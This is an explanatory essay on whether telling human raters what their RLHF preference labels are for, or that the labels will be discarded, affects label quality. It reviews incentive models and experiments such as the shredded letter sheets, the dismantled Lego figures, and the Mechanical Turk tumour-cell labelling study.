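# Does telling raters what their labels are for, or that they will be discarded, change the quality of AI preference data?

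## The question, and what counts as a better label

Companies train AI chatbots partly on human judgements. They pay raters to read two answers to the same question and record which is better, then train the chatbot to give the kind of answer raters choose. It is hard to tell how carefully a rater chose, because a thoughtful choice and a hurried one produce the same click. One easy way to influence that care is to tell raters something about their work, such as that it makes AI safer or that it will be discarded. The question is whether such statements change the quality of the data, and in which direction.

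### From one click to a trained model

HelpSteer, a public dataset of AI answers, includes two answers to the prompt "What is the history of the bed?" One traces beds from platforms of wood and stone through feather mattresses to water beds, and the other from mats of leaves and branches through Egypt and Greece to futons. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, give the pair as an example with no clear winner. A rater reads both answers and clicks on the one they judge better, and the record of that choice is called a preference label.

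Raters spend most of their effort reading. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tracked raters' mouse movements and found that they re-read an answer in roughly half of all comparisons. Agreement between raters was higher when they re-read. It was lower when they spent a long time reading, probably because hard pairs take longer, so reading time is a poor measure of how careful a rater is.

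Developers then use the label in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the kinds of answers that people labelled as better. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes the simplest form of RLHF in four steps. First, raters compare outputs. Second, the developer combines the judgements where several people rated the same item. Third, the developer uses the results to train a reward model, which scores answers to predict which one raters would prefer. Fourth, the developer adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

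The usual link between clicks and scores is the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Equal scores predict a 50 per cent chance, and a one-point lead predicts about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to fit these predictions to the clicks as closely as possible. A click on the feather-mattress answer slightly raises its score and the scores of similar answers. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs, using the clicks for the same purpose.

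Raters never see the result of their labels, and developers cannot easily trace it back to individual raters. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that the finished model reflects many raters' labels mixed with data from other sources, so its performance reveals little about any one person's effort.

Some raters also do red-teaming, which means they try to make a model produce harmful or forbidden output, then record and rate what happens. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 4.8 lists "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" as work the company obtains through outside data-work platforms. The quotation comes from ConductAtlas, a site that compares platforms' terms.

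### What an employer can tell a rater

Task instructions can give raters a criterion without explaining what the labels are for. In one experiment, Liu, Cai and colleagues asked raters to pick the safer response, meaning the one less likely to harm or offend society. They told raters about pay and a bonus, but not what the labels were for. Experimenters call this a no-context condition when they use it as a comparison group.

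An employer can add a purpose frame, a statement of what the work is for or whom it helps. The purpose may be AI safety or something unrelated. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, for example, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) told online workers that they were marking tumour cells for medical researchers. With a discard frame, the employer tells workers that nobody will keep or use their output. A weaker warning is that the work may go unused, which would be true for many projects. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, dropped 151 of its 972 main judgements after quality checks.

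### Four outcomes inside the word "quality"

Any of these statements can change who takes part. Suppose 80 careful raters get 90 per cent of items right and 20 careless ones get 60 per cent, for an average of 84 per cent. If a discouraging message drives away half of the careless raters, the average rises to about 87 per cent, although nobody has worked any harder. Such attrition, in which workers leave before producing usable output, can make the remaining groups differ. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) hints that raters' attitudes may matter too. Among people correcting AI-suggested labels, those who disliked AI made more needless corrections but were more accurate overall, because they missed fewer errors. More than half of the participants never answered the attitude survey, so the pattern is only suggestive. Still, a recruiting message that appeals to AI enthusiasts could change the labels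 by changing who signs up.

Volume is how much work people do, measured by the share who start and the number of items each completes. It is the easiest outcome to measure and the least related to the quality of a given label.

Accuracy is the share of labels that match a known correct answer or an agreed reference answer. It works well for labelling tumour cells but badly for preferences about the history of the bed. Even the same person may not repeat a choice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later and picked the same side in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. What accuracy could mean here depends on what the label stands for, and Coyne distinguishes three possibilities. If raters extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, a better label is one the designers would have given. If raters supply evidence, a better label more closely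 matches the facts or what the community thinks. If raters have authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public, there is no outside answer to match, and disagreement between them is not a sign of failure. A careless click makes the data worse on all three views, while a changed opinion does so only on some.

That last possibility is label shift, a change in which answer raters choose rather than in how carefully they choose it. A rater who learns that the labels will make AI safer may have a reason to prefer the more cautious of two answers, whereas a worker marking the centres of dots gains no reason to mark them differently on learning that the dots are tumour cells. *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* (2026), a study of language models, opens by noting that a human assistant who knows what a summary is for may write a different one, without error or laziness. Coyne adds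 that asking raters whether a system should be able to produce an output, rather than whether the output is offensive, invites them to act as decision-makers. Telling raters what their labels are for could have a similar effect even if the question stays the same.

Wording alone may move ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a survey of fifteen people in which rephrasing a question without changing its meaning moved average scores by 17.7 points across two pairs of questions, though the shift was statistically significant in only one pair. The sample is tiny and the survey did not vary what people were told their answers were for, so it shows little more than that such shifts can happen.

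Collecting more labels does not correct a shift that raters share. Suppose half of raters would choose the cautious answer with no stated purpose, and 60% would choose it after hearing about safety. Collecting ten times as many labels from raters who had heard about safety would give a more precise estimate of the 60%, but it would not show that the figure was 50% without the stated purpose. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) argues more generally that influences pushing raters in random directions average out, while a push in a common direction carries over into the reward model. The paper is concerned with distress among raters and proposes a hypothesis and an audit plan without trial data, but the same arithmetic applies to a sentence that every rater reads. A developer who wants raters to apply a safety policy may welcome the shift, but a developer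 who wants to know what the public prefers should not welcome it.

### A model of the rater's choice

Liu, Wang and colleagues treat the rater as someone who weighs pay against effort. The rater chooses a level of care, defined as the probability of judging a comparison properly instead of guessing, and the number of labels stays fixed. The rater in their model gets nothing from the work being useful, so a purpose frame could not affect care at all. Adding usefulness, and writing out the threat of a check, gives a simple model of the choice for each label:

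payoff = W + V·k·a − p·L·(1 − a) − E(a).

Here a is care, from 0 to 1, and W is the flat payment. V is the value the rater places on a careful label that someone uses, and k is the chance, in the rater's mind, that someone will use it. The chance that a check exposes a careless label is p, and L is what the rater then loses, such as a bonus or access to future work. E(a) is the cost of effort, which climbs faster as care increases. The rater does best by adding care until the next bit of it costs as much as it brings in:

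V·k + p·L = E′(a),

where E′(a) is the cost of that next bit. The flat payment W has dropped out. It helps decide whether a person takes the job, since the whole payoff has to beat whatever else they could do with the time, but it gives no reason to read more closely once they have started.

In an invented example, usefulness is worth 2 cents a label, the threat of a check is worth 4, and E(a) is 5a² cents, so E′(a) is 10a. The rater then chooses a care level of 0.6. A purpose frame that doubles V raises care to 0.8. A discard frame sets k to zero, and probably p too, since there is little reason to check labels that will be discarded. If so, both reasons for care disappear and a falls to 0.

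| What the rater hears | Usefulness, V·k | Threat of a check, p·L |
|---|---|---|
| The labels serve AI safety | Rises if the rater cares about AI safety | No direct change |
| The labels serve another good cause | Rises if the rater cares about that cause | No direct change |
| Nothing | Rests on the rater's own guess | Rests on the rater's own guess |
| The labels may go unused | Falls in proportion to the stated risk | Depends on whether checks come first |
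| Nobody will keep the labels | Falls to zero | Falls to about zero, unless pay still depends on a check |

Raters who expect their labels to be discarded may still read a few answers with interest, so predicting complete carelessness goes too far. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, a classic paper on pay for jobs with several parts, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) assume that people enjoy working up to some limit, so people on a fixed wage put in some effort even without a bonus.

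Telling raters that their labels will be discarded suggests both that the work is pointless and that nobody will check it. If accuracy falls, either could be the reason, and comparing a discard group with a no-context group cannot separate the two. Chandler and Kapelner attribute the lower accuracy of their discard group to the absence of checks. A large loss in the discard group also doesn't imply a large gain from telling raters what their labels are for, which works only by making the task seem useful. Raters may have guessed the purpose already, since someone comparing two chatbot answers can probably work out what the comparison is for.

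Preference labels are also harder to check than labels of tumour cells, so discarding them takes away less checking. On the bed question, either answer is defensible, so a check can expose very little. If raters know this, p is small from the start, and usefulness should account for more of the care they take.

### When pay rewards only volume

The model so far holds the number of labels fixed, but real raters can usually trade number against care. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain why workers tend to trade care for number. They treat attention as a single pool, so giving more of it to one part of a job makes it harder to attend to the others. Their example is a factory worker whose output is easy to count but whose quality of work is hard to measure. Paying that worker per piece may raise output but lower quality. They also prove that when the unmeasured part of a job is essential to its value,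 the best contract of the kind they study may be a fixed wage with no bonus for the measured part, even if the worker does not mind risk.

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, tried this in Chinese factories, offering bonuses for quantity while inspectors recorded quality without the workers' knowledge. Workers gave up quality for quantity, but the effect was statistically significant only among those on a flat base wage. The researchers attribute this to piece-rate workers already having a reason to hurry, which left less room for a bonus to lower quality.

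A rater paid a fixed fee per comparison is doing piece work. The employer counts clicks and mostly cannot see care, so the rater already has a reason to rush. A purpose frame, which tells raters what their labels are for, adds motivation but doesn't direct it toward care or speed. A rater who wants to help AI safety might read each pair twice, or might do forty pairs instead of twenty. The theory doesn't predict which, because it depends on what the rater believes would help. Telling raters that the work matters is therefore a different treatment from telling them that careful work matters. In the tumour-cell experiment, the purpose frame raised quantity without a significant change in accuracy, so a study that measured only accuracy would have recorded no effect.

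### The missing trial

Searches of the preprint literature turned up no randomised trial that varied whether raters were told what their RLHF preference labels were for, or that the labels would be discarded. The searches could have missed a trial published only in a journal or run inside a company. The nearest experiments varied other parts of the task. Liu, Cai and colleagues recruited 90 raters for nine safety comparisons each and varied the attention check. Half the raters got gold questions, which had a known answer and looked like all the others, and half got questions that openly told them which response to select. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), three groups of raters received the same training and differed only in the wording of the preference question, which in two of the groups leaned towards a particular theory of how people compare behaviour.

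## Shredded letter sheets and dismantled Lego models

Experiments with letter puzzles and Lego come closer to the discard frame, because the experimenters destroyed people's work as it was produced. In *Man's search for meaning*, Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) paid students for dull, repetitive tasks and varied what happened to each finished piece. They treat work as meaningful if it has recognition, purpose or both. Recognition means that another person acknowledges the finished work, with or without praise. A rater who gets only a message confirming that forty comparisons arrived has recognition without purpose. Purpose means that workers can connect the work to some objective, even one they do not care about. A rater who is told that the comparisons will teach a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests has purpose, even if nobody acknowledges the work afterward.

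### Filed, ignored or shredded

In the first experiment, 104 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked one at a time. Each received a sheet of seemingly random letters and earned 55 cents for finding ten pairs of adjacent s's. The second sheet paid 50 cents, the third 45, and so on down to nothing for the twelfth. Students could stop whenever they liked, so the number of sheets each student completed measures the lowest pay that student would accept for a sheet.

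The experimenter handled the sheets differently in three groups, and the instructions told students in advance what would happen to theirs. The 35 students in the acknowledged group wrote their names on each sheet, and the experimenter looked it over and filed it in a folder. The 35 students in the ignored group didn't write their names, and the experimenter put each sheet on a tall stack of papers without looking at it. For the remaining 34 students, the experimenter fed each sheet straight into a shredder.

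Students completed an average of 9.03 sheets in the acknowledged group, 6.77 in the ignored group and 6.34 in the shredded group. Almost half of the acknowledged group kept working until the pay reached zero. Because shredding destroyed any evidence of careless work, students in the shredded group could have collected pay for sheets they had barely read. Anyone who cared only about money and effort should therefore have completed more sheets in that group than in the acknowledged group.

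Ignoring people's work accounted for most of the drop in output. On average, the ignored group completed 2.26 fewer sheets than the acknowledged group, and the shredded group completed 2.69 fewer. The difference of 0.43 between the ignored and shredded groups had a one-sided p-value of 0.24, so if shredding had no added effect, chance would produce a drop at least that large about a quarter of the time. Ariely and colleagues had expected an act as blatant as shredding to matter more.

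The likely reason is that the experiment mostly varied recognition. No student learned why anyone would want pairs of s's. Students in the acknowledged group put their names on their sheets and someone read them, and neither happened in the other two groups. Filing a sheet hints that someone may want it later, so purpose varied a little too. But a student who had just seen an unnamed sheet put on a stack unread could guess that nobody would ever want it. In the model of the rater's choice, k, the perceived chance that someone will use the work, may already have been close to zero for students whose sheets were stacked rather than shredded.

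The experimenter who looked over the acknowledged sheets was also checking them, or seemed to be. This only slightly complicates the interpretation, because having to work carefully makes each sheet more tiresome and should lead people to stop sooner, yet the acknowledged students went on for longer. Ariely and colleagues suggest that supervision can raise morale when workers take it as interest in them.

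Preference raters who never hear back are much like the ignored group. If they respond in the same way, silence has already reduced the amount of work they do, and a discard frame would reduce it only a little more. Showing them that somebody reads their labels might then have a larger effect than a discard frame. But a website that sends no reply is less pointed than a person who sets your work aside unread in front of you. Also, with about 35 students in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a real effect of the shredder.

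The experiment also provides little evidence about accuracy. Ariely and colleagues checked the surviving sheets and found no cheating in the acknowledged or ignored groups, so the ignored students did less work but did it honestly. They could not check the shredded group, which most resembles raters told their labels will be discarded. If those students skipped letters, they did less work than the count of 6.34 sheets suggests, and shredding had a larger effect.

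### The letter task in Spain and Norway

Pascual-Ezama, Prelec and Dunfield (2013) repeated the experiment with closer checks in *Motivation, money, prestige and cheats*, giving the letter task to 60 Spanish students, 20 in each group. This time the groups handed in similar numbers of sheets, averaging 8.80 per student in the acknowledged group, 8.20 in the ignored group and 8.15 in the shredded group. But the acknowledged group had completed 99 per cent of its sheets, or nearly nine per student, while the ignored group had completed only 47 per cent, or about four per student. Most of the unfinished sheets were blank.

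The shredded sheets again could not be checked directly, so the researchers compared times. Students spent 4.03 minutes per sheet when their work was acknowledged, 2.91 when it was ignored and 2.94 when it was shredded. Pascual-Ezama and colleagues conclude that the shredded group also cheated. That is plausible, but time is a rough guide to cheating here, because the share of sheets finished was about half as large in the ignored group as in the acknowledged group, while time per sheet was only 28 per cent lower.

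The MIT students left early, while the Spanish students stayed and handed in blanks. Pascual-Ezama and colleagues suggest that MIT's honour code and possible cultural differences may explain this, but they tested neither. In both places the ignored students did less real work, which meant lower volume at MIT and lower accuracy in Spain.

The Spanish pattern is more worrying for preference data, because a careless click is harder to spot than a blank sheet. But the Spanish result is weaker evidence than the MIT result that recognition matters. An experimenter who looks at a sheet will notice that it is blank, so fear of getting caught could explain the 99 per cent on its own. The researchers treat it mainly as a result about supervision.

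In one of two follow-ups with new participants, the researchers promised to announce the fastest workers' names to the class. The ignored and shredded groups then spent less time on the task, and the ignored group finished no more sheets. In the other, the researchers switched to word-search puzzles and compared people who had ranked them first among four newspaper puzzles with people who had ranked them last. When the experimenter ignored the work, even those who liked word searches best finished only 63 per cent of the sheets they handed in.

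A Norwegian master's thesis, *The effect of task meaning and peer effects on labor supply* (Nazarova and Laurila, 2015), found neither the MIT pattern nor the Spanish one. It tested 122 students at the University of Stavanger. In the low-meaning condition, the experimenter crumpled each sheet unread and threw it in a waste bin instead of shredding it. The discarded sheets could therefore still be marked for accuracy, which no one had been able to do with shredded ones. Among the 60 students who worked alone, those whose work went into a folder completed an average of 12.27 sheets and missed 2.40 letter pairs each, about 2 per cent of all pairs. Those whose work went into the bin completed 11.70 sheets and missed 1.27 pairs, about 1 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

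Other students worked with a second participant in the room. When their sheets went into the bin, they missed an average of 3.77 pairs, significantly more than students who worked alone and whose sheets were also binned. However, this was one of several comparisons, and the researchers could not tell cheating from honest mistakes.

The thesis is only weak evidence that discarding work is harmless. Students earned one krone per sheet for the eleventh through fifteenth sheets and nothing after that, so many may have stopped at about the same point whatever happened to their work. Nazarova and Laurila raise this possibility. They also report that several participants came mainly to help two fellow students finish a thesis. Discarding the sheets did not interfere with that purpose. Raters who think they are helping researchers might likewise keep trying after a discard notice, unless they also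 learn from the notice that the research does not need them.

### Figures that came apart

For their second experiment, Ariely and colleagues recruited 40 male undergraduates at Harvard to build Bionicles, Lego figures of 40 pieces each. The first figure took about ten minutes and paid $2.00, and each later one paid 11 cents less than the one before. For half of the students, the finished figures accumulated on the desk. For the other half, the experimenter took each finished figure apart while the student built the next one, and put the pieces back in their box for the student to build again. The researchers named this condition after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must push a boulder uphill forever.

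Students built an average of 10.6 Lego figures when the experimenter left them standing and 7.2 when the experimenter took them apart, a drop of about a third (one-sided p = 0.005). The researchers also paid other people to predict the result. Most got the direction right, but the average guess was only about half the real gap.

The Lego experiment comes closer to varying purpose, since the experimenter dealt with both groups in person and kept a visible count for both. But a row of identical Lego figures has no obvious use in either condition, so the experiment changed only how hard the pointlessness was to ignore. Ariely and colleagues add that making someone do pointless work can look like a show of power. Reading in the instructions that labels will be deleted is much milder than watching someone undo your work, so the Lego result probably overstates the effect of such an instruction.

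The Lego task also could not measure differences in accuracy, because the pieces fit together in only one way and nobody had trouble with them. But the results do hint at who quits. When the figures stayed on the desk, students who had built their first one quickly tended to build more in total (a correlation of 0.45). When the experimenter took the figures apart, there was no clear relationship (−0.27, not distinguishable from zero). Fast builders earn more per hour and so have more reason to stay, but in the Sisyphus group they stayed no longer than anyone else. With 20 students per group, this is only suggestive. If raters behaved the same way, the people who quit because of a discouraging message would not necessarily be the careless ones.

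*The role of task meaning on output in groups* (Bäker and Mechtel, 2018) used the Lego task, according to Nazarova and Laurila. It too found that people working alone produced less when the task had little meaning, but the loss disappeared when another participant was present. Online raters usually work alone, as the affected participants did.

### A data-entry job that someone needed, or nobody did

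The MIT and Harvard students all knew they were taking part in research, so even a shredded sheet contributed a little to science. Ariely and colleagues point out that this was true in every group, so it cannot explain the differences between them. But in an ordinary job, people told that their work is useless have less reason to think it serves some other purpose.

Kosfeld, Neckermann and Yang (2014), in *Knowing that You Matter, Matters!*, used a task closer to an ordinary job. They hired 413 students in Hangzhou, China, to type paper questionnaires into a database in one two-hour session, at a fixed wage of 50 yuan (about $8). A research assistant told some students that researchers needed the data as soon as possible to begin their analysis. She told the others that the data had already been entered, but that another researcher insisted on paying for a second round. Her manner suggested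 that she thought this was senseless and doubted that anyone would use the result.

The researchers combined each message with one of three reward schemes: the fixed wage alone, the wage plus 1 yuan per questionnaire, or the wage plus a smiley-face button for whoever in the group entered the most. The assistant presented the button in front of everyone. The table gives the average number of survey questions each student entered.

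| What the assistant said | Fixed wage | Wage plus piece rate | Wage plus button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers need the data | 1,844 | 1,941 | 1,853 |
| The data are already in | 1,598 | 1,736 | 1,889 |

On the fixed wage, students who heard that the data were needed entered 15.4 per cent more than those who thought the work was redundant. The standard deviation was about 340 questions, according to a column about the study on VoxEU, an economics website, so the gap was about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for a few sentences of introduction. Among students who thought the work was redundant, the piece rate raised output by 8.6 per cent and the button raised it by 18.2 per cent.

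The button did almost nothing for students who already believed the data were needed. Kosfeld and colleagues think that purpose and recognition both work by improving how workers look to themselves and others, and that a second boost of this kind adds less than the first. They reject the explanation that students were already typing as fast as they could, because the piece rate raised output further, to 1,941. But that rise was only 5 per cent and was not statistically significant in a direct comparison, so a limit on typing speed could still be part of the explanation. The button was also a prize for winning a contest, whereas the acknowledged students at MIT only had their sheets glanced at and put in a folder. The result is therefore weak evidence that raters who know what their labels are for gain nothing from hearing that someone read them.

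Error rates did not differ systematically between the groups, so the extra speed evidently did not harm accuracy. Two-thirds of students made mistakes on fewer than 1 per cent of entries, which left little room for telling students the purpose to improve accuracy. Every student was also asked to enter the data correctly, whatever the assistant had said about its use. Copying a ticked box is far easier than deciding which of two chatbot answers is better, and a rater who speeds up by 15 per cent may have to read less of each answer.

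The 15 per cent gap also can't be attributed to the purpose frame alone. The experiment had no group that was given no context, so the gap could come from encouragement in one group, discouragement in the other, or both. The assistant's dismissive manner may also have contributed. Chandler and Kapelner included a no-context group in their online tumour-cell experiment and also measured accuracy.

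## Labelling tumour cells with a purpose, without one, and for the bin

Chandler and Kapelner ran a version of the shredder experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where employers post short tasks for registered workers. They hired 2,471 people, 1,318 in the United States and 1,153 in India. They posted the task under an alias as an ordinary image-labelling job. Unlike the students at MIT, the workers had no sign that it was an experiment.

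### What each group saw

Before any paid work, workers had to pass a colour-blindness test, watch a three-minute instructional video they could not skip, and pass a quiz. Chandler and Kapelner deliberately left this stage unpaid to give half-hearted workers a reason to leave, so that differences in willingness would show up in who stayed.

The paid task was to click on the exact centre of every cell in an image. The researchers arranged the same 90 easily recognised cells into ten similar-looking images. Each image took about five minutes. Workers earned 10 cents for the first image, 9 for the second, and so on down to 2 cents, which they then earned for each further image they chose to label.

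The 845 workers in the purpose group learned from a video that researchers had more medical images than they could label and needed ordinary people to help find cancerous tumour cells. They heard "tumor", "cells" and similar words 16 times before their first image, and the labelling screen repeated the point in eight places. Each time they decided whether to label another image, they saw a photograph of a researcher. The video ended by thanking them and praising the "selfless contributions" of people like them. This framing combined purpose with recognition, so the experiment cannot show which mattered.

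The 798 workers in the no-context group got the same instructions, but with the cells called "objects of interest" and without a reason for marking them.

The 828 workers in the discard group got the no-context version and were told repeatedly that their work would be discarded. Before the video, they read that the system would not record their labels, and they could leave. An extra quiz question made them acknowledge that they were using a test system that would discard their work, and a red message on the labelling screen reminded them. After each image, they read that "NONE of your points will be saved because we are testing our system", and that they would still get paid.

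The quiz complicates the comparison. One question asked what would happen if a worker clicked inaccurately, and the correct answer, "All of the above", covered rejected work, exclusion from the employer's future tasks, and inaccurate results for scientists who were depending on the worker. The other two groups took the same quiz with "objects of interest" in place of tumour cells. If that was the only change, the no-context group read a hint that scientists wanted the labels. The discard group read that the employer might reject careless work, and later read that they would be paid for labels nobody would save.

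### How many started, and how long they kept going

The table gives Chandler and Kapelner's averages for the three groups. The accuracy rows give the share of cells that workers marked within a set distance of the true centre.

| | Purpose | No context | Discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Completed five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Images per worker who completed at least one | 7.12 | 6.11 | 5.94 |
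| Accuracy within two pixels, averaged over workers | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Accuracy within five pixels, averaged over workers | 93.0% | 90.4% | 88.3% |
| Rating of the task's meaning, out of 5 | 4.37 | 3.54 | 3.44 |

The purpose frame raised both measures of volume. In regressions controlling for the worker's country, it increased the share who completed an image by 4.6 percentage points (p < 0.05) and the share who completed five or more by 8.5 points (p < 0.001). The second is a relative increase of almost a quarter.

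The discard frame had weaker effects on volume. It lowered the share who completed an image by 4.0 points (p = 0.057, or 0.082 after adjusting for workers' age and sex and the time they worked). The 2.8-point drop in the share who completed five or more could easily be due to chance. Even the loss of participants may overstate people's dislike of pointless work, because only the discard group was explicitly invited to leave and had an extra quiz question to get through.

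Multiplying the share who started by the number of images each starter completed gives the output per recruited worker:

- purpose: 0.806 × 7.12 = 5.7 images
- no context: 0.762 × 6.11 = 4.7 images
- discard: 0.723 × 5.94 = 4.3 images

By this measure, the purpose frame raised output by 23 per cent and the discard frame lowered it by 8 per cent. Most of the gain from purpose came from people carrying on for longer. Those who started the task labelled 17 per cent more images each, while the share of people who started rose by 6 per cent.

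Output per recruit is also safer to compare than images per starter because, as Chandler and Kapelner warn, the frames changed who started. It counts everyone assigned to a group, including those who left without labelling any images, so the random assignment keeps the comparison fair.

Chandler and Kapelner also conclude that people will accept less pay for meaningful work. The purpose group earned an average of $1.34 an hour, the no-context group $1.41 and the discard group $1.49. But some of this pattern arises because the pay per image fell as workers labelled more, and neither the purpose group nor the discard group differed from the no-context group by a statistically significant amount.

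### Accuracy in the regressions

The video stressed that workers should click as close to the centre of each cell as possible. Nearly everyone clicked within five pixels, so Chandler and Kapelner based their main analysis on the stricter two-pixel measure, which separated careful workers from hasty ones more clearly.

The regression covered 12,724 labelled images. The purpose frame raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7 points. (The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies by chance.) The discard frame lowered accuracy by 7.2 points (standard error 2.1 points, p < 0.001), which means six or seven fewer cells marked precisely on an image of 90. The standard errors are clustered by worker because labels from the same worker resemble one another and so carry less information than the same number of independent labels.

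The estimate is too imprecise to show that telling labellers the purpose has no effect on accuracy. The data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 4. A gain of 4 points would be more than half the size of the loss from telling labellers their work would be discarded.

The purpose frame did seem to affect American workers, raising their accuracy by an estimated 3.9 points (p = 0.092, or p = 0.044 after adjusting for the image, the worker's age and sex, the timing and the number of images already done). Among Indian workers, accuracy fell by an estimated 3.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

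The American result has some support, because Chandler and Kapelner had predicted that Indian workers would respond less to meaning. They cited a survey in which 27 per cent of Indian workers and 14 per cent of American workers relied on Mechanical Turk as a primary source of income. The purpose frame also raised Americans' ratings of the task's meaning by 1.3 points and Indians' by only 0.6. But the gain in accuracy passes the usual 5 per cent threshold only after adjustment, and it is one of many results they examined by country. Other results did not fit their prediction. The purpose frame increased the share of high-output workers by similar amounts in both countries. The discard frame reduced accuracy by 6.1 points in the United States and 8.7 in India, and chance could easily explain the difference between the two.

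### Two averages of the same clicks

The benefit of purpose appears larger in the table above than in the regression. Averaged over workers, accuracy was 67.6 per cent in the purpose group and 65.1 per cent in the no-context group, a gain of 2.5 points, compared with 0.7 in the regression. The loss from telling workers their labels would be discarded is smaller in the worker averages, at 3.7 points, than in the regression, at 7.2.

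The worker average counts each person once, while the regression counts each image once, so a worker who labels 30 images has 30 times the influence of a worker who labels one. If worker *i* labels Nᵢ images with accuracy aᵢ, the two averages are related by

label average = worker average + Cov(N, a) / mean(N).

Cov(N, a) is the covariance between the number of images a worker labels and that worker's accuracy. If workers who label more images are less accurate, the covariance is negative, and the average accuracy across labels is lower than the average across workers.

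Compared with the first five images, accuracy was 1.8 points lower on the sixth to tenth and 14 points lower after the tenth. Chandler and Kapelner suspect the most prolific workers were going too fast. The person who worked longest labelled 77 images in 2 hours and 35 minutes, or about two minutes each, compared with an average of five. Fatigue could also explain the drop, as could low pay, since workers earned only 2 cents for each image from the ninth onward.

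A few people can strongly affect the label average. Sixteen workers stopped after earning exactly one dollar, which takes 32 images at these rates. They were less than 1 per cent of the people who labelled anything, but they labelled about 4 per cent of the images.

An invented example shows how a purpose frame can raise average accuracy per worker while lowering it per label. Suppose that, with no context, nine workers each label 4 images at 66 per cent accuracy and a tenth worker labels 20 at 55 per cent. The worker average is 64.9 per cent and the label average is 62.1. Ten similar workers are then told that they are helping cancer research. Eight of them label 4 images each at 70 per cent, and two label 20 each at 55 per cent. The worker average rises to 67.0 per cent, but the label average falls to 61.7 because the frame has led one more worker to label many images hastily.

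Late images explain only part of the gap in the real data. Adjusting for them and the other controls raises the regression estimate for purpose from 0.7 to 1.4 points, still short of 2.5. The remaining difference could mean that purpose improved accuracy less among workers who labelled many images than among those who labelled a few and stopped.

Chandler and Kapelner conclude that purpose raises quantity and discarding lowers accuracy. This contrast is much weaker when each worker counts once. By a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, the 2.5-point accuracy gain from purpose is a little over two standard errors from zero, and the 3.7-point loss from discarding is about three. On the five-pixel measure, the gain from purpose (2.6 points) is slightly larger than the loss from discarding (2.1 points). These comparisons do not adjust for country, but they suggest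 that the typical worker in the purpose group took somewhat more care.

Statisticians face the same choice in trials that assign whole clusters, such as villages or schools, to a treatment. Bugni, Shaikh and colleagues (2022), in *Inference for Cluster Randomized Experiments with Non-ignorable Cluster Sizes*, distinguish an average effect that counts each cluster equally from one that weights clusters by size. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* (2023) explains that, for a simple difference in averages, the two differ when the effect varies with cluster size. *Saturation in G* (2026) recommends choosing between them according to whether the researcher is interested in the average individual or the average cluster. Bugni and colleagues reviewed five years of such experiments in one economics journal and found that most articles did not discuss which effect they wanted to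 estimate, and that up to a third used methods that might not estimate either one.

In the tumour-cell experiment, the frames changed how many images people labelled. The regression estimate therefore mixes a change in how carefully people worked with a change in who supplied the labels.

Someone buying a dataset should look at that mixture, because the buyer receives labels, and a careless worker does damage in proportion to the number of images they label. Recruits given the purpose frame labelled 23 per cent more images on average, with about the same accuracy by that measure. The worker average is better for judging whether hearing about a purpose makes a person more careful. If a buyer limited each worker to ten images, the result would probably be closer to the worker average, because the limit would remove the least accurate labels and most of the difference in weight between workers.

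### Discarded also meant unchecked

Workers who are told their labels will be discarded have no reason to think the work is useful, but they also have no reason to expect a check. The 7.2-point figure therefore probably overstates how much pointlessness alone affects accuracy. The size of the overstatement depends on how strongly online workers respond to checking.

Several field experiments suggest that many people do respond to monitoring. Burbano and Chiles (2022), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, hired online workers to enter information into the contact pages of websites, with bonuses for phoning the owners. The researchers secretly ran the websites and the phone numbers, so they could see who skipped the work and who claimed bonuses dishonestly. Telling workers that someone might monitor them reduced misconduct, even on the website task, where the threat was hard to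 believe. Jensen, Lyons and colleagues (2020), in *Conspicuous Monitoring and Remote Work*, made the monitoring of remote workers in Kenya more visible without changing their pay contracts. The workers improved on parts of the job that, like precise clicking in the tumour-cell study, earned them nothing extra.

Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, varied how often a call-centre company audited its employees. A significant fraction shirked more when audits became rarer, but many did not change their behaviour. How employees responded was related to how well they thought the company treated them.

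A check can even make work worse. Herz and Zihlmann (2025), in *Adverse effects of control*, paid 693 Mechanical Turk workers a flat dollar to extract information from 20 pictures of lacrosse matches. In the first round, all of them knew the employer would accept and pay for any work, so they could have marked every picture as unreadable and collected the dollar. In the second round, with new pictures, half continued on the same terms, while the other half learned they would lose the payment if they marked more than eight pictures as unreadable. That rule reduced the number of pictures workers got right by 5.5 per cent, and by 20.5 per cent among the hardest third. The workers who had spent the most time in the first round accounted for most of the decline. Without the rule, people still got roughly 13 of the 20 pictures right.

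So a guarantee of payment does not by itself make people stop trying, and pointlessness may explain some of the loss when labels are discarded. But Herz and Zihlmann deliberately designed a check that workers could evade by entering false information, and they imposed it on people who had already worked without one. Their result doesn't show that workers would be just as accurate without a check on accuracy itself. Missing checks probably account for part of the 7.2 points, but no one can work out how much from Chandler and Kapelner's data. Measuring that would require a group whose labels the employer checks and then throws away.

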